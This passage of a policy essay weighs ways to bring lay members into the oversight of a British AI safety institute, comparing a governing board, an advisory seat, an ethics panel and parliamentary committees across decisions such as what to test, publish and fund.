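Vetting for clearance can take months, however, and it may rule out people with debts, criminal records or close relatives in certain countries, some of whom would bring a view that the board lacks. A cleared member also can't tell the public why she objected. That makes the right of appeal in Clinton's memorandum valuable, because it gives a dissenter somewhere to take her objection. A British version might let her write to the minister and to the Intelligence and Security Committee, the group of MPs and peers that oversees the intelligence agencies.

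Much of the work needs no clearance. Lay members can debate a publication deadline, the standard terms for companies or the division of grant money without learning anything about weapons. Even before the July test, a board would have needed no technical details to discuss whether to let models reach real people with the filters off.

Developers' trust is a harder problem than official secrecy, because developers can refuse to submit their models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. A company that is already hesitating will not be reassured to learn that a bus driver has joined the board. Leaking a secret could end a professional tester's career, but Fisk could return to driving a bus.

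An Act could make it a crime for board members to disclose what a company had told them in confidence, as the law already does for many regulators' staff. No AI safety institute is known to have tried this, so there is no good evidence on whether it would satisfy the companies. A cautious minister could start with lay members who see no company secrets and widen their access later.

### An advisory seat, an ethics panel or Parliament

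Lay people could also take part without a governing board. The table compares what they could do under each arrangement and includes Parliament as the existing check.

| Decision | Lay seats on a governing board | Lay place on the advisory board | Ethics panel with lay members | Parliamentary committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks to test | Vote, within the remit the minister sets | Advice, if the directors ask | No part | Questions and recommendations |
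| What to publish | Vote on general rules | Advice, if the directors ask | Only for tests it has reviewed | Requests for documents, with little access to secret ones |
| Terms with developers | Vote on standard terms | Advice, if the directors ask | No part | Public questions to both sides |
| Grants | Vote on how to divide the money | Advice, if the directors ask | Only for research that could harm people | Scrutiny of spending afterwards |
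| Risks to outsiders | Vote on rules, with a small group for urgent cases | Advice, probably on general policy | Review before the test | Inquiry after an incident |

A lay place on the advisory board would be the quickest to arrange, because a minister could appoint Fisk next week without an Act or a change to the institute's legal form. She could in principle comment on anything, but her influence would depend on what the directors chose to show her. The appointment would be worth more if the directors had to publish the board's advice and their reasons for rejecting any of it.

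Parliament already examines the institute, and MPs come from outside the AI profession and have a better claim than any appointee to represent the public. On 13 October 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then from four AI companies, and finally from the institute and senior officials. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) notes that MPs asked the companies how they work with the institute. An advisory board that meets in private cannot put the same pressure on a company.

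But select committees mostly learn about decisions afterwards. Under government rules, civil servants who appear before them speak on behalf of ministers, so the institute's directors are not free to criticise their minister's priorities. The Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret material, but its remit covers only particular agencies and offices, and the government would probably have to add the institute to that remit.

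An ethics panel would be best placed to review a test like July's. The institute could set one up itself, with perhaps four specialists and three lay members, and send it any proposal that might affect people outside the building. The persuasion experiments would clearly qualify too, since they involved tens of thousands of members of the public. The panel would need to know who a test might harm and how the staff would stop it, but it would seldom need a company's secrets.

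The panel's authority would depend on the rules. A drug trial in Britain cannot lawfully start without a favourable opinion from an ethics committee. West Midlands Police has a weaker committee, which reviews proposed data tools and publishes advice that the chief constable can reject. An institute could begin with an advisory panel like this. Without waiting for Parliament, it could also publicly promise not to run any test the panel refused, though a later director could withdraw that promise.

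The panel's weakness is that it can judge only the tests that staff propose. It might have stopped the models from reaching a stranger in July 2026, but it would have had no part in the decision to leave bias out of the institute's remit.
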